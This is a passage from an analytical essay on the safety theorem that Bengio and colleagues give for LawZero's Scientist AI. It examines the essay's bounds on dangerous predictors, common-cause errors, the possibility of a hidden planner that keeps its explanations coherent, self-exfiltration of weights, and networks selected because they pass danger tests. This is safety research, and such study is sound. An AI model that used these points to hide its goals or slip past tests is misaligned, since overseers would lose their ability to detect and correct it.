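In this example, 10,000 of a million directions matter, so the average share is 1%. Bengio and colleagues expect K_B(t) to be of the same order as m. The last column of this table sets K_B(t) to exactly 10,000 and omits the two remaining terms.

| Share of error that makes a predictor dangerous | Bound with K = 0 | Bound with K = 10,000 |
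|---|---|---|
| 1% | No protection | No protection |
| 2% | 10^−850 | No protection |
| 10% | About 10^−31,000 | About 10^−27,000 |

The result ranges from near-certain protection to none, depending on a threshold that nobody has measured. The table also shows that a "small" C_bad can be enormous in absolute terms. A K of 10,000 allows training to multiply the dangerous share by about 10^4,343, which is harmless only if the share started far below 10^-4,343.

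### When one cause produces every error

A network doesn't make 10,000 separate decisions about 10,000 chatbot replies. It uses the same weights for all of them and may rely on a single learned rule about how emotional dependence develops. Suppose that in one predictor out of a million in the band, this rule makes gradual manipulation look harmless. Such a predictor misjudges every safety-critical reply, so the dangerous share is about

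0.000001 + 0.999999 × 10^−20,000 ≈ 0.000001.

The probability of harm is now the probability of the common cause instead of 10^−20,000. It no longer depends on the number of errors, so a harm that required a million misjudgments would be just as likely.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because R_shell is defined as the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever causes their errors. But it removes the main reason to expect that share to be astronomically small. The appendix counts only independent errors toward the number that must occur together, so if one faulty rule produces all 10,000 errors, they count as one.

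LawZero's design makes common causes of error more likely. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to forecast future events with the same causal mechanisms that explain past ones, and they want one fact about the world to account for what many different sources have written. That should help the predictor generalize, but a flaw in a mechanism will cause errors wherever the predictor uses it. If those errors affect many training questions, they raise the loss noticeably, so training strongly favors correcting the mechanism. The danger is greatest for mechanisms that few training questions depend on.

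Bengio and colleagues concede a version of this problem. The loss barely changes along some directions, called flat directions, and a loss band can contain a huge number of predictors that differ only along them. If the errors that matter for a harm lie along flat directions, the sparsity in the appendix can disappear. The missing theory of valve corrosion discussed earlier would be such an error, because it barely affected the average loss.

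### What limited enrichment assumes

Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic given its main assumption, that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors in a loss band. As written, the assumption requires only that C_bad be finite. If dangerous predictors make up 10^−20,000 of a band before training and 10% of it afterward, C_bad is 10^19,999, which is finite, and the theorem correctly limits the probability of danger in that band to 10%. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is therefore reassuring only if C_bad is also small enough.

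Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, describes a similar gap in a popular argument against evolution. Creationists argue, for example, that so few of the possible proteins work that chance could not have found one that does. But natural selection doesn't search at random, and neither does training, which routinely finds networks that would almost never arise by chance. The LawZero argument is better because it addresses selection. Natural selection favors working proteins because they help organisms survive, but nothing comparable in consequence-invariant training favors dangerous predictors.

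It is unclear whether training could favor them for some other reason. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant summarizes the argument that the model with the best predictions is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses by expected results, because consequentialists can handle many kinds of problems that a collection of rules of thumb can't. If that is right, pressure for accuracy alone could produce networks with goals, and C_bad could be large even if training doesn't reward outcomes. Another participant objects that this describes an existing agent trapped in a box and told to predict, when developers actually fit a model to past observations and extrapolate from it.

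Bengio and colleagues reply that a planner hidden in the weights could show up in the system's explanations for its answers, which people can inspect. Otherwise, it would have to keep those explanations coherent while making a long series of wrong estimates of harm, and the objective penalizes those errors. They admit that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, so inspection wouldn't necessarily expose the planner. They also argue that such a network would have a higher loss, but they don't show that it is rare among networks with the same loss, which the theorem requires.

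### The bands at either end of training

R_shell is the largest dangerous share in any band, including the bands that contain untrained networks. This matters little for a predictor that only answers users' questions, but it is a problem when the predictor checks another AI system.

Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example would harm its users if nobody checked its replies. With an untrained predictor, the 2026 guardrail approves every reply, as it did in the dam example. Approving every reply is far more dangerous than approving none, so almost every untrained predictor would count as dangerous. R_shell would then be close to 1, and since C_bad is never below 1, the theorem would allow any probability of danger.

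The appendix to the safety case addresses this problem by bounding the danger in each band separately and weighting each bound by the chance that training is in that band. The untrained bands therefore stop contributing to the overall bound once training has left them.

The dangerous share matters most in the bands with low loss, because the finished predictor will be in one of them, but random networks almost never land there. Someone guessing at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions would have about a 10^−216 chance of getting at least 950 right. In practice, a researcher drawing random networks would never find one that did that well, let alone enough to measure what share are dangerous.

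Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics that estimate how common rare states are. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the network keeps moving among good settings. These methods can reach low losses, but they use the same signals as ordinary training to get there. To estimate R_shell, they would have to run until their results no longer depended on the route they took. A sampler that stopped too early could find too few or too many dangerous predictors.

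### Danger according to the posterior

The theorem measures danger by a_H, so it misses any harm that the posterior's estimate of harm misses. That estimate is causal because it compares what would happen if the system released its answers with what would happen if it released nothing.

Published criticism appears to have focused more on the Scientist AI in general than on the theorem, but one objection bears directly on this comparison. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a system can't work out the correct causal model without taking actions or making causal assumptions, however much data it has. If two events tend to occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. The critic answered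 that a system relying on what people have written about causes would be an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

The objection is overstated, because a fixed dataset can include the results of past experiments. LawZero's design also restricts its causal models to those in which causes come before their effects, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberate tests of how predictions affect events. The objection is more convincing for a powerful predictor's effects on society, which nobody has been able to test. The posterior's estimate of danger there would depend heavily on its prior.

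Each bound also covers only one harm. Bengio and colleagues give examples such as a system copying its weights to an outside server, or helping one actor concentrate economic or political power. If developers listed 1,000 harms and proved a ceiling of one in a million for each, the combined ceiling could be as high as one in a thousand. Lowering A_safe, the limit on permitted harm, also makes the theorem harder to use because it puts more predictors in the dangerous category and can raise R_shell.

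### A ceiling that compute doesn't lower

The theorem sets one ceiling for the whole of training. In the example with three bands, the ceiling was 15 in a million. A training run would satisfy it whether the probability of danger fell from 14 in a million to 1 in a million or rose from 1 to 14. Neither the predictor's accuracy nor the amount of compute appears on the right-hand side of the bound, so the theorem can't show that more compute makes a Scientist AI safer.

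Longer training can raise the bound. C_bad has to cover the worst enrichment at any step, so adding steps can increase it but never reduce it. If training enriched the dangerous share at most threefold in the first million steps and at most tenfold in the second million, C_bad would rise from 3 to 10. R_shell would stay the same, because it depends only on the random starting weights, the loss bands and the definition of danger.

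Spending more compute on additional training runs has a similar effect. If each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs produces one could be nearly one in a thousand.

In the appendix, Bengio and colleagues suggest two ways a ceiling might fall, but prove neither. First, training moves into bands with lower loss as it proceeds, and dangerous predictors may be rarer there because less error is available for a harmful pattern. Second, a larger network might help. The answers of a network with 10 billion weights can vary in at most 10 billion independent ways, however many questions exist, so adding weights could increase d_B and make any particular pattern of errors rarer. Either gain would have to exceed any rise in K_B(t), and common causes could keep the effective number of independent errors small at every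 network size.

A constant bound on danger would still be valuable if it were low enough. Developers could then add compute to improve accuracy without knowing how close the predictor was to the posterior, and without fearing that training would pass through a stage where hidden goals were likely. Extra compute would be acceptable with respect to that risk, but this wouldn't show that it improves safety.

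### How experiments could refute the argument

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test whether R_shell is small. Researchers would train many networks from independent random starts and record the loss band each one ends up in. Red teams would then search those bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would refute the claim that they are rare there.

A red team that optimizes a network to be dangerous may succeed even if dangerous networks make up only 10^−20,000 of the band, because it adds a training signal toward danger that LawZero's training leaves out. One success would show that dangerous networks exist at that loss, which the theorem allows. To refute the claim that R_shell is small, researchers need to estimate how common those networks are.

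In a further test, concerning K_B(t), researchers would take networks with the same loss and check whether the features that training responds to can predict which networks are dangerous. A strong correlation would mean that training could favor dangerous predictors by accident. The test has to use substitute measures of danger, as the appendix recommends, because the formal definition relies on a posterior that nobody can compute for a large model.

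Researchers would learn much less from finding no dangerous predictors. If 1,000 independent training runs produced none, they could say with 95% confidence that the probability of a run producing one was below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs, again with no dangerous predictors. That many runs is feasible only for small networks, so researchers would have to extrapolate the result to large ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments can refute a claim that dangerous predictors are rare but can't certify it without further argument. By counting dangerous predictors among trained networks, researchers could at least estimate the probability bounded by the theorem without needing separate values for C_bad and R_shell.

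Developers would also have to be careful about how they used the test results. If they discarded a network because a test predicted that releasing its answers would cause harm, they would be selecting predictors for their consequences. Read literally, the rule for consequence-invariant training forbids this even when the aim is safety. One practical reason for the rule is that developers who keep retraining until a network passes a danger test may end up with one that is dangerous in ways the test doesn't detect. They could instead use a failed test to correct the objective or the data and then start again, but doing this many times would also favor whatever passes the test.
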